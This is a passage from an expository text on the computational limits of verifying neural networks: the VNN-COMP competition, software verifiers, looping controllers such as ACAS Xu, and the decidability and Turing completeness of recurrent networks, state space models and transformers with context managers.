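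$$1 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdots (2n - 3),$$

where swapping the two numbers in a single addition doesn't count as a new way. Ten numbers allow 34,459,425 ways, and fifty allow about $3 \times 10^{76}$. That is for one node and one input.

A faster way to find the possible results for one node is to store, for each subset of the numbers, every total that some order of addition produces, starting with the smallest subsets. The totals for a larger subset come from splitting it into two parts in every possible way and adding each stored total for one part to each stored total for the other. Ten numbers have only 28,501 such splits across all their subsets, although some require more than one addition. The work still grows exponentially with the number of terms. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the smallest or largest possible total is NP-hard, because an earlier paper proved this for the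 similar problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error.

If a machine's order of addition varies between runs, an exhaustive check that runs every input once covers each input only for the order used in that run.

### How far the tools reach

Tools for the real-valued model have advanced furthest. They combine activation patterns with bounds that settle many patterns at once. In the earlier small network, if a is between 2.5 and 3 and b is between 0 and 0.5, interval arithmetic shows that a − b lies between 2 and 3. ReLU(a − b) is therefore active, ReLU(b − a) is inactive, and the output is at least 2, so the tool doesn't have to check the other three patterns. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the problem, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating the active and inactive cases of one node separately, and computes tighter bounds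 for each part. This method is called branch and bound, and its running time depends on how many splits it needs.

Developers compare these tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest with 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 groups. In the previous year, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 groups. The problems vary widely in size:

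| Problems (2026) | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Number of problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

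Even the smallest of these has too many inputs to enumerate. α,β-CROWN, which runs branch and bound on GPUs, won in both years. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, came second in 2026. SobolBox, which only runs the network, came twelfth. It reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound", as the lower bound for methods that only run the network would suggest.

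A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a guess must be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points on average. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it. A proof therefore counts as correct if no competitor produces a valid counterexample, which is weaker evidence than an independent check of the proof.

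Floating-point arithmetic also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both be correct, one for the original problem and one for the relaxed version. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers calculate its output with a fixed version of one software library. If that output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against tools that proved the property.

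The competition judges counterexamples by running a floating-point program, while many of the tools prove properties of the real-valued model. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary can depend on the program's numerical details. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to allow for floating-point error when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Software verifiers instead analyse the program code of a network, including its number formats and rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 tasks written in C. The tasks range from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. In each task, the verifier must prove or refute a property, such as that the 32-bit version of SoftSign never decreases. Software verification is undecidable in general, but Manino and colleagues made sure that all their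 tasks are decidable.

On average, the verifiers gave correct answers on 11% of the tasks and wrong answers on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. About one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time. Manino and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was missing support for standard mathematical functions such as tanh, but adding the code for these functions to the tasks made little difference.

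The researchers needed to know the right answers to score the tools. For 370 of the tasks, they built the network or layer so that the answer was known. For another 211, which covered mathematical functions, activation functions and networks that approximate polynomials, they found the answers by brute force.

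## Loops with bounded memory

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu runs a neural network once a second, and a language model runs once for every token it writes. In both cases, one run affects the next. ACAS Xu's previous advisory determines which of its networks runs, and each new token becomes part of the text that the language model reads. Anyone who relies on such a system needs to know how the whole sequence of runs behaves, including whether it ever leads to a collision.

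The state of a looping system is everything it carries from one step to the next. If $s_t$ is the state at step t and $x_t$ is any new input that arrives, each step has the form

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_t),$$

where F is the network together with any ordinary code around it. The state includes memory that is easy to overlook, such as the internal numbers of a random number generator or a file that the program will read again later.

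### A fixed number of steps

If the loop runs T times, we can unroll it by making T copies of the network and feeding the output of each copy into the next. The result is a feedforward network T times as deep, with the same weights in every copy. Its inputs are the starting state and the T new inputs, so the exhaustion theorem applies unchanged. If the specification also covers the intermediate states, the unrolled network can output them all.

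Suppose a system has five collision-avoidance networks, one for each previous advisory, and rounds its sensor readings to the 860,672 grid points that Jia and Rinard used. Ten readings in a row allow about $2 \times 10^{59}$ sequences, but checking every sequence would mostly repeat the same evaluations, because the controller carries forward only the previous advisory, which has five possible values. Running each network on each grid point takes about 4.3 million evaluations and shows which advisories can follow which, for any number of steps.

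How a question specifies the time bound T also matters. *Iterated Narrow Networks* distinguishes bounds written in unary, as T tally marks, from bounds written in binary. As with the bit widths discussed earlier, a binary bound can be exponentially larger than the length of the question that contains it, so a list of the inputs that cause a failure may be too long to serve as a short proof.

### States that repeat

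Without a limit on T, the unrolling never ends. But a state of m bits has at most $2^m$ possible values, so at least two of the first $2^m + 1$ states must be equal. If no new inputs arrive, each state determines the next, so once a state repeats, the loop cycles forever. We can therefore decide whether the loop ever reaches a given state by running it for $2^m$ steps. If the state hasn't appeared by then, it never will. The same test decides whether the loop ever stops, a question that is undecidable for programs with unlimited memory.

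Here is an example with three bits of state, so s is a whole number from 0 to 7. The network computes

$$F(s) = 7 - \mathrm{ReLU}(7 - 2s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 7).$$

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The intermediate values need more than three bits, but the loop doesn't carry them forward, so they aren't part of the state. Starting from 1, the loop goes through 2, 4 and 6, then back to 2, so it never reaches 0. We can also search backwards from 0. Only 0 and 7 lead to 0, and no state leads to 7, so the loop reaches 0 only if it starts at 0 or 7.

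Now suppose a new input of 0 or 1 arrives at each step, and the program adds it to F(s). Each state then has two possible successors. We can search the graph that has the states as points and an arrow from each state to each successor. From 1, the loop can reach 2 or 3, then 4, 5, 6 or 7, and then 0, for example with the inputs 1, 1, 0. The search follows each arrow only once, so it needs at most 16 evaluations to cover input sequences of every length.

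The graph also shows whether the loop can avoid a given state forever. It can exactly when it can reach and follow a cycle without passing through that state. For example, if the input is always 0, the loop stays in the cycle 2, 4, 6 and never reaches state 0. If the environment also has finitely many states and follows known rules, its bits count towards m and the same search works.

Minsky (1967), in *Computation*, stated the argument for machines in general. A finite-state machine left to itself "will fall eventually into a perfectly periodic repetitive pattern", and the period can't exceed the number of states. He also warned against attaching much significance to arguments that rest mainly on finiteness. A machine with a million two-state parts, equivalent to 125 kilobytes of memory, has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states, a number with about 300,000 digits. Even if it changed state at the frequency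 of cosmic rays, the time galaxies take to evolve would be negligible compared with the time needed to go through them all.

According to *Minsky's neural automata*, Minsky began in the same book with simple circuits such as switches and counters, then proved that for every finite-state machine, there is a neural network that can simulate it. Networks that run in a loop with bounded memory can therefore do exactly what finite-state machines can do.

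### Searching a graph that is too large to store

A 300-bit state, which fits in ten 32-bit numbers, has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible values. An ordinary graph search must store every state it visits, so it would need an impossible amount of memory as well as time. Other search methods can avoid the memory requirement, though they may still need an impossible amount of time.

Without new inputs, the search only needs to store the current state and a step counter. With new inputs, it can use a method that Walter Savitch published in 1970. To test whether state b is reachable from state a within $2^k$ steps, the algorithm tries every state c as a midpoint, testing whether a leads to c and c leads to b within $2^{k-1}$ steps each. It splits these tests in the same way until only single steps remain, which it checks by running the network. In the three-bit example, 1 leads to 0 within four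 steps with 3 as the midpoint, because 1 leads to 3 in one step and 3 leads to 0 in two.

The algorithm tests the two halves one after the other in the same memory. No path needs more than $2^m$ steps, so there are at most about m levels of halving, and each level stores a few states. For 300 bits, this takes tens of kilobytes. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, although the method is even slower than an ordinary search because it repeats the same tests many times.

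Deciding whether a looping network ever reaches a certain state is PSPACE-complete. Networks can imitate Boolean circuits, and a circuit can compute one step of any computer with m bits of memory. A looping network can therefore run any program that fits in that memory, so the problem includes deciding whether such a program ever outputs "yes". Verifying a single pass is only NP-complete, so the loop makes verification harder unless NP and PSPACE are equal.

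### Recurrent networks and token windows

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. If the hidden state holds d numbers of b bits each, it can take at most $2^{db}$ values. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) shows that language models built from the simplest such networks, whose units can only be on or off, can represent exactly the same probability distributions over texts as finite-state machines that choose each symbol at random and then move to a state determined by the current state and that symbol.

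The state of a language model with a fixed window is the text in that window. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes this as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. With V tokens in the vocabulary and a window of K tokens, there are $V^K$ full windows, and each has at most V possible successors.

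If the program always chooses the token with the highest score, the model must eventually stop or repeat itself forever. But for a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens, this is only guaranteed to happen within about $10^{5000}$ steps. The guarantee also assumes that the same window always produces the same token. The batch-size effects that He and colleagues measured break this assumption, so a search has to treat them as additional inputs.

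If the program chooses tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, reachability is easy to decide but not very informative. In exact arithmetic, every token has a probability above zero, so the model can produce any text, though in 32-bit arithmetic extremely small probabilities round to zero. The probability that the model produces a certain text is more useful to know. For a finite Markov chain, this is also computable in principle, by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each state.

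Replacing old text with a summary doesn't remove the limit. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, analyse a fixed model that reads a long input piece by piece and summarises its window whenever it fills up. They prove that such a system needs only a constant amount of memory, so it can't, for example, recognise whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal. There are more possible first strings than states, so two different first strings must leave the system in the same state, and it can't distinguish them afterwards. A larger window allows exponentially more states, but still finitely many. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, likewise treats a deterministic model with bounded-length input as a finite-state machine, and shows that external memory can remove the restriction.

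In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) study transformers whose weights take a fixed number of bits, but whose context window can be longer for longer inputs. They prove that when the window's length s is at least the length of the input, these transformers solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to s.

One direction of the proof is simple, because a computer can simulate the transformer by storing the last s tokens. For the other direction, the transformer uses its window as a queue. Each token represents one memory cell together with the current state of the simulated machine. The transformer reads the oldest token and writes an updated one at the end, so the whole memory passes through the window repeatedly. A computation of t steps takes about t × s tokens. The window limits how much the model can store but not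 how long it can compute. If the window's length is polynomial in the input length, the transformers can solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Inputs of any length

State space models are an alternative to transformers for processing text. Each layer keeps a list of numbers h and updates it with the rule

$$h_t = A(x_t)\, h_{t-1} + B(x_t),$$

and then a feedforward network computes the layer's output. In time-invariant models, the matrix A is always the same. In diagonal models, A can depend on the input but only multiplies each entry of h by its own factor.

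Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, asked whether any input sequence, of any length, makes a given state space model output 1. This is undecidable if the model uses exact arithmetic. Their proof uses programs whose only memory is two whole-number counters, which a program can raise, lower and compare with 0. Minsky had shown that the halting problem is undecidable even for these programs. For each one, Alsmann and Lange build a model that checks a supposed record of the program's run. The first layer calculates the counters, the second checks each step against the program's rules, and the third adds up the errors. The model outputs 1 only for a correct record that ends with the program halting, so some input makes it output 1 exactly when the program halts.

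To check a step, the second layer has to store the previous one, which it does with the rule $h_t = h_{t-1}/4 + x_t$, where each x is 0 or 1. For example, after the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, h is 1.078125. When the current input is 1, h lies between 1 and 13/12 if the previous input was 0, and between 5/4 and 4/3 if it was 1. These ranges don't overlap, so a feedforward network can recover the previous input from h, and six bits of precision are enough for this.

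The counters need more precision as the run gets longer. After n steps they can't exceed n, so it is enough for the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of the input length, and the problem is undecidable in that case too. It becomes decidable if either the input length or the number of bits has a limit:

| Restriction | Time-invariant models | Diagonal models |
|---|---|---|
| None, or logarithmic precision | Undecidable | Undecidable |
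| Input length at most n, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Input length at most n, in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant bit width | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete from 6 bits |
| Bit width given in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Bit width given in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

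With a fixed bit width, the proof of decidability again relies on repeated states. A model with L layers, each storing d numbers of b bits, has at most $2^{Ldb}$ combined states. On a long enough input, the model must be in the same state at two positions. Removing the symbols between them leaves the final output unchanged, so if a long input makes the model output 1, a shorter one does too. Alsmann and Lange conclude that checking inputs of up to $2^{2Ldb}$ symbols is enough. Their algorithm guesses such an input one symbol at a time, storing only the current state and a counter, and Savitch's method turns this into a deterministic search in PSPACE.

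The matching lower bound for diagonal models comes from a logic for describing sequences, with statements such as "p stays true until q becomes true". To evaluate this statement, the model multiplies a stored value by 0 or 1, depending on the current input. Time-invariant models can't do this because their matrix never changes. Nobody knows whether the problem is easier for them or whether the same lower bound holds but needs a different proof.

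Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern for transformer encoders, which process the whole input at once instead of one symbol at a time. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, they proved that the same question is undecidable for a class of encoders, both in exact arithmetic and with logarithmic precision. Their proof uses a tiling problem. The input lists the tiles of a triangle row by row, and the encoder checks that neighbouring tiles fit together. If the input length is limited, satisfiability is NP-complete when the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete when it is written in binary.

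In fixed-width arithmetic, the problem is decidable for inputs of any length. An encoder labels each position with numbers instead of carrying a state along the input, and with finitely many bits these labels must eventually repeat or stop changing. The arithmetic also limits how finely the encoder can distinguish long inputs. If the labels repeat with a fixed period, Sälzer and colleagues can remove unnecessary parts of a long input without changing the output, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. If the labels can be arbitrary, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard. The hardness proofs assume that the encoder attends only to the highest-scoring positions, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for softmax, the smoother rule that most transformers use.

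### From single advisories to collisions

An aircraft's position ten seconds after an ACAS Xu advisory depends on how the aircraft turns and on the advisories that follow, so a rule about a single advisory, such as the "strong right" rule, doesn't determine it. Each advisory also changes the readings that the next network receives. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked whether the early prototype's 45 networks prevent collisions. They assumed nearly ideal conditions, with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. The controlled aircraft (the "ownship") also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory immediately, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one. The two aircraft either stay at the same altitude or approach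 it at a steady rate. They start more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. A collision means being less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude, and the analysis checks for this once a second.

Bak and Tran then changed the controller so that it rounds the relative position, the heading and the two speeds before running a network. This resembles Jia and Rinard's rounding layer, but it rounds the state of the aircraft instead of the distance and angles that the network receives. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they divided all possible collisions into

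$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

cases. The factors are the ranges of position, ownship speed, intruder speed and heading, followed by the previous advisory and whether the altitude difference is changing.

For each case, the algorithm works backwards from the collision:

1. It calculates every situation one second earlier from which the last advisory would have led to this case.
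2. It divides these situations into rounding cells and runs the networks on each cell.
3. It keeps only the cells in which a network would really have given that advisory.
4. It repeats the process from those cells.

If no cells remain, the case can't occur. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from a valid start to a collision.

The search usually found such a path in under a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting situations with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one example, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft come within 309 feet of each other. In another, the ownship has already crossed the intruder's path and is moving away. The system turns it back, causing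 a collision that would not have happened otherwise.

Most of these collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the rounding steps for position and speed. With these changes, they proved that the rounded system is safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, just below this speed range.

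A slow intruder doesn't guarantee safety either. In one collision, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the end, its angle passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range, and the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran think this jump probably causes the collision.

Random simulation finds some of the same problems but misses the more extreme ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude, averaging 17 collisions per batch. The fastest ownship in any of these collisions flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. With a changing altitude difference, only about one batch in 14 contained a collision.

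The controller receives only finitely many different inputs, but this method cannot rely on enumeration alone, because the aircraft model uses real numbers for positions and speeds and so has infinitely many states. For any one advisory, the motion over one second is a linear transformation, so the algorithm can represent infinitely many states as a single shape with flat sides and calculate exactly which states lead to it. However, there is no limit like $2^m$ on the number of steps. Bak and Tran acknowledge that a backward path could in theory continue forever without reaching a valid start, although this never happened in their tests.

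The safety proof also has two limits. It rules out collisions only at one-second intervals, and two aircraft each flying towards the other at 1,200 feet per second cover 2,400 feet between them in that time, more than twice the width of the collision zone. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks. Like Jia and Rinard's check, the proof also applies only to the controller with rounding. If the rounded system is unsafe, one can keep making the rounding steps smaller until the search finds a collision in the original system or the rounded system passes, but passing still doesn't show that the original networks are safe.

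## Loops with unbounded memory

A loop with bounded memory must eventually repeat a state. If memory has no limit, the loop can keep reaching new states forever, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will ever reach a given state. This is true even if the network in the loop is small and never changes.

### A network that runs any program

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this with the two-counter programs mentioned earlier, whose halting problem is undecidable. Such a program is a numbered list of instructions of four kinds:

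| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| INC(i) | Add 1 to counter i and go to the next line |
| DEC(i) | Subtract 1 from counter i unless it is 0, and go to the next line |
| JZ(i, m) | Go to line m if counter i is 0, otherwise to the next line |
| STOP | End the program |

Both counters start at 0 and can hold any whole number. The current line $p$ and the counters $c_0$ and $c_1$ completely describe the program's state. For each program, Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that takes these three numbers as input and outputs their values after one instruction. The environment, which in a real control system might be an aircraft or a car, here only returns the network's output as its next input.

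The network first has to pick out the current line. For each line ℓ, it can compute a switch:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - \ell + 1), \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)).$$

If p = ℓ, then h = 1 and a = 1. If p is any other line number, a = 0. Each line then has its own piece of network, which performs the instruction if a = 1 and copies its three inputs if a = 0:

- INC(0) adds a to both p and $c_0$.
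- DEC(0) adds a to p and replaces $c_0$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(c_0 - a)$.
- JZ(0, m) computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - c_0)$, which is 1 only if the line is current and the counter is 0. The new line number is $p + a + (m - \ell - 1)z$.

All the pieces run in parallel, and the last layer adds up their outputs. A program with k lines has k − 1 pieces, because STOP doesn't need one. At most one piece changes the input, so the sum contains k − 2 surplus copies of it, which the last layer subtracts.

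Here is a program with four lines:

```
0: INC(0)
1: JZ(0, 3)
2: JZ(1, 0)
3: STOP
```

Line 0 raises counter 0. Line 1 would jump to STOP if counter 0 were 0. Line 2 always jumps back to the start, because counter 1 stays at 0. In the first four passes, the network computes the following values, written as (line, counter 0, counter 1):

| Input | Piece for line 0 | Piece for line 1 | Piece for line 2 | Sum minus two copies of the input |
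|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |

Counter 0 rises by 1 every three passes, so no state ever repeats and the loop never reaches line 3. This is easy to see for such a short program, but a general algorithm would have to give the right answer for every program. The loop reaches the last line if and only if the program stops, so an algorithm that decided what such loops can reach would solve the halting problem.

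Schilling and Zimmermann conclude that reachability is undecidable even for networks with integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. It remains undecidable when the loop starts from a single state and the target is a fixed value of one output. Only the width of the layers grows with the program. The problem is also undecidable with one hidden layer if the number of inputs may grow. In that version, seven passes through one wide layer replace a single pass through the original network, and a 1 that moves through seven extra positions shows which passes to count. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved a similar result for recurrent networks in 1991. Schilling and Zimmermann say the value of their own construction is mainly pedagogical.

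For a single starting state, the problem is still semi-decidable, because one can run the loop until it reaches the target. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this to infinitely many starting states when the environment is simple enough, such as one that switches between finitely many linear rules, as some models of adaptive cruise control do. They write real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and use a finite automaton to check whether an input and an output match. By chaining k copies of the automaton, they can test whether any starting state leads to the target in k steps. If the target is a failure, trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on will find one if it exists, but may never confirm that the system is safe.

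### What finite precision changes

Most of this construction works in finite precision. The switches are always 0 or 1, and any given program needs only a limited number of bits for its weights and line numbers. The counters are the exception, because they must be able to hold any whole number, and with a fixed number of bits they eventually overflow.

Suppose the loop keeps only eight bits of each number between passes, so values range from 0 to 255. If results wrap around, counter 0 goes from 255 to 0 on pass 766 of the four-line program. Line 1 then jumps to STOP on pass 767, so this version halts although the original program never does. If the counter stays at 255 instead, the program still runs forever, but its states now repeat, so we can prove that it never halts by simulating it until a repeat occurs. A 32-bit floating-point counter would stop increasing at $2^{24}$, where adding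 1 has no effect. All of these versions are decidable, but they are different systems from the one in the proof and can give different answers.

The construction in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (November 2026) relies on unlimited precision instead of unlimited range. Its networks have four nodes per layer, and their inputs and outputs all stay between 0 and 1. They simulate a Turing machine, a model of a general computer in which a head moves along an unlimited tape one cell at a time and rewrites symbols according to a finite list of rules. The first input number stores the tape to the left of the head, the second stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape, and the third is scratch space. Each tape symbol is a base-4 digit, 1 or 3, as in the earlier encoding of logic formulas. To move the head, the network multiplies one number by 4, which brings the next digit to the front, and divides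 the other by 4 to make room for a new digit. With a fixed number of bits, the numbers could store only a fixed number of tape cells.

The fourth number handles inputs that are not valid codes. Verification usually concerns every input in some box, and most numbers between 0 and 1 contain the digits 0 or 2. The network can't convert these into valid codes, because it computes a continuous function and the valid codes have gaps between them. Any continuous function from a whole box into the set of valid codes must give the same code everywhere. Instead, the network checks each digit as it reads it, using the function

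$$\mathrm{err}(y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - y - \mathrm{ReLU}(5 - 2y - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - y + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - y)))),$$

where y is 4 times the stored number. For a stored number of 31/64, y is 1.9375, the first digit is 1, and the error is 0. For 0.6, y is 2.4, the first digit is 2, and the error is 0.4. The fourth number records the largest error so far, and the target requires it to be 0. An input with an invalid digit can therefore never count as a successful run once the machine has read that digit.

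Deciding whether some input in a box reaches the target is NP-complete if a limit on the number of passes is given in unary, and NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is given in binary. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable. The construction also works for a universal Turing machine, which reads the description of another program from its tape and runs it. A single fixed network is then enough, and only the starting state varies between questions.

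The simulation has to be exact because each move of the head can multiply an error by 4, so an error of ε can grow to about $4^k\varepsilon$ after k moves. The researchers believe the problem becomes easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, since such networks can't magnify digits, but they leave the question open.

### Three ways to manage a context window

A deployed language model has fixed weights, fixed precision and a fixed context window, so any unlimited memory has to come from the software around it. Cui and colleagues describe the model and this software together as a transformer, a rule for choosing the next token from the transformer's scores, and a context manager. The context manager stores the text and decides which tokens the transformer receives at each step. They keep the transformer fixed and compare what the system can compute with different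 context managers.

A summarising manager replaces old text with a summary and needs only a constant amount of memory. Cui and colleagues give the compacting commands in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI as examples.

An appending manager keeps the text in a queue. The model reads the tokens at the front, and the manager adds the model's output to the end and deletes the first token. The text keeps its original length, but over many steps the system can reread and rewrite all of it. Hao Wang studied such queue systems in 1963 under the name Lag systems.

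Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, show how such a queue can imitate the movements of a Turing machine's head with a window of only two tokens. Take the text A B C* D, where the star marks the head's position. The model copies the first token of each pair, but adds a star if the second token has one and removes any star from the first:

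| Text | Window | Token appended |
|---|---|---|
| A B C* D | A B | A |
| B C* D A | B C* | B* |
| C* D A B* | C* D | C |
| D A B* C | | |

The text has rotated and the star has moved one place to the left, from C to B. Moving it to the right is much harder. Each new token depends on an old token and its right-hand neighbour, so information can travel only leftwards. To reach the place on the star's right, a signal has to go round the whole circle while other markers keep track of where it started. This takes $n(n-1)^2 + n + 1$ steps for a text of n tokens, or almost a billion steps for 1,000 tokens.

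In this way, the system can simulate a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine that can use only the part of the tape that holds its input. Cui and colleagues also prove the converse, so a fixed transformer with an appending manager is exactly as powerful as a machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input.

Letting the model sometimes append two tokens in one step removes the limit. The text can then grow, and the system becomes Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Schuurmans and colleagues need this only when the head reaches the end of the text and a new blank cell must be added, so without the rules for that case the text can never get longer.

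External memory that the model can read and write has the same effect, as Schuurmans argued in 2023. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves a similar result for agents, which combine finite-precision transformers with a memory and simple tools. However, a fixed transformer of this kind is not Turing-complete on its own.

These comparisons are meaningful only if the manager is simple. If it could run Python programs, the whole system would be Turing-complete whatever model it contained. Cui and colleagues therefore allow it only a fixed number of extra memory cells and basic operations such as moving tokens in a queue.

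Experiments with real models show that the model itself has to do little more than apply a finite list of rules. Schuurmans and colleagues translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into 2,027 rules, each giving the output for one pair of symbols. They found a prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857, only 14 of which append two symbols, and found a prompt that worked for Meta's Llama 4.

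This proof is an exhaustive check. The simulation uses only the listed rules, so testing 1,857 inputs shows that the loop will run every program correctly, as long as the model always gives the same output for the same input. Lewandowski and colleagues ensured this by fixing all random seeds and always choosing the highest-scoring token. They also got randomly initialised networks to apply every rule by training only a translation between the rules' symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. They take this as evidence that training makes models easier to program but doesn't give them their computational power. However, a lookup table with 1,857 rows could replace the model in this loop, so the unlimited power comes from the growing queue. This supports Cui and colleagues' view that the manager matters more than the transformer.

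### A fixed system or a growing family

Many papers have claimed that transformers are Turing-complete, but Cui and colleagues argue that most of the proofs apply to what they call a scaling family, not to a fixed system that handles inputs of every length. In a scaling family, the window or the number of bits grows with the input or with the length of the computation, so longer inputs need a different model.

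They compare scaling families to Boolean circuits. John Savage proved in 1972 that if a program solves a problem in T(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for each n there is a circuit of size at most proportional to $T(n)^2$ that solves it for inputs of that length. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so this does not imply that a single circuit can run every program.

By this distinction, the transformers in Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) form a scaling family, because the window grows with the memory that the computation needs. Their *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) greatly reduces the number of tokens needed for each simulated step, but still requires a window that grows with memory. Schuurmans and colleagues, by contrast, describe a fixed system, because the window always holds the same number of tokens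 and only the queue outside the model grows.

In Li and Wang's defence, the transformers in their family share all parameters except the encoding of token positions, which an explicit formula adjusts to lengthen the window. A short program could therefore produce every transformer in the family, and the program and its transformers together can run any computation. But anyone who deploys one of these transformers has to choose a window length, and the system then has finitely many states.

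The distinction affects which questions are undecidable. We can decide whether a given one of Li and Wang's transformers ever produces a certain token, because its window limits its memory. The undecidable question is whether a transformer produces the token at some window length, much like the earlier question about programs that write out an infinite sequence of networks. For Schuurmans and colleagues' system, the undecidable question is about one model with one queue.

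### When each run is decidable but the whole is not

The appending manager is an intermediate case. If its text has n tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are at most $V^n$ possible texts. Each run must therefore stop or repeat an earlier text within that many steps, so we can decide whether a given input leads to a bad output. Textbooks use the same argument for linear bounded automata. Montana State University's *Chapter 5* gives the number of configurations as $q \cdot n \cdot g^n$ for a machine with q states, g symbols and n tape cells.

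But no algorithm can decide, for every linear bounded automaton, whether it accepts any input at all (the emptiness problem). MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 10* proves this by building, for any program M and input w, a linear bounded automaton that checks whether a text is a complete record of M running on w and accepting it, like the records in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. To compare two neighbouring steps, the automaton moves back and forth between them and marks the symbols it has already compared. It needs no space beyond the text itself, because a longer run has a longer record, so the automaton has more memory for checking it.

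The automaton accepts some text exactly if M accepts w, so an algorithm for the emptiness problem would also decide whether a given program accepts a given input. No algorithm can do this, just as none can decide halting. A record of the four-line program would have to begin (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), and no finite record can continue correctly and end at line 3. The checker for this program therefore rejects every text, but testing texts one at a time would never prove it.

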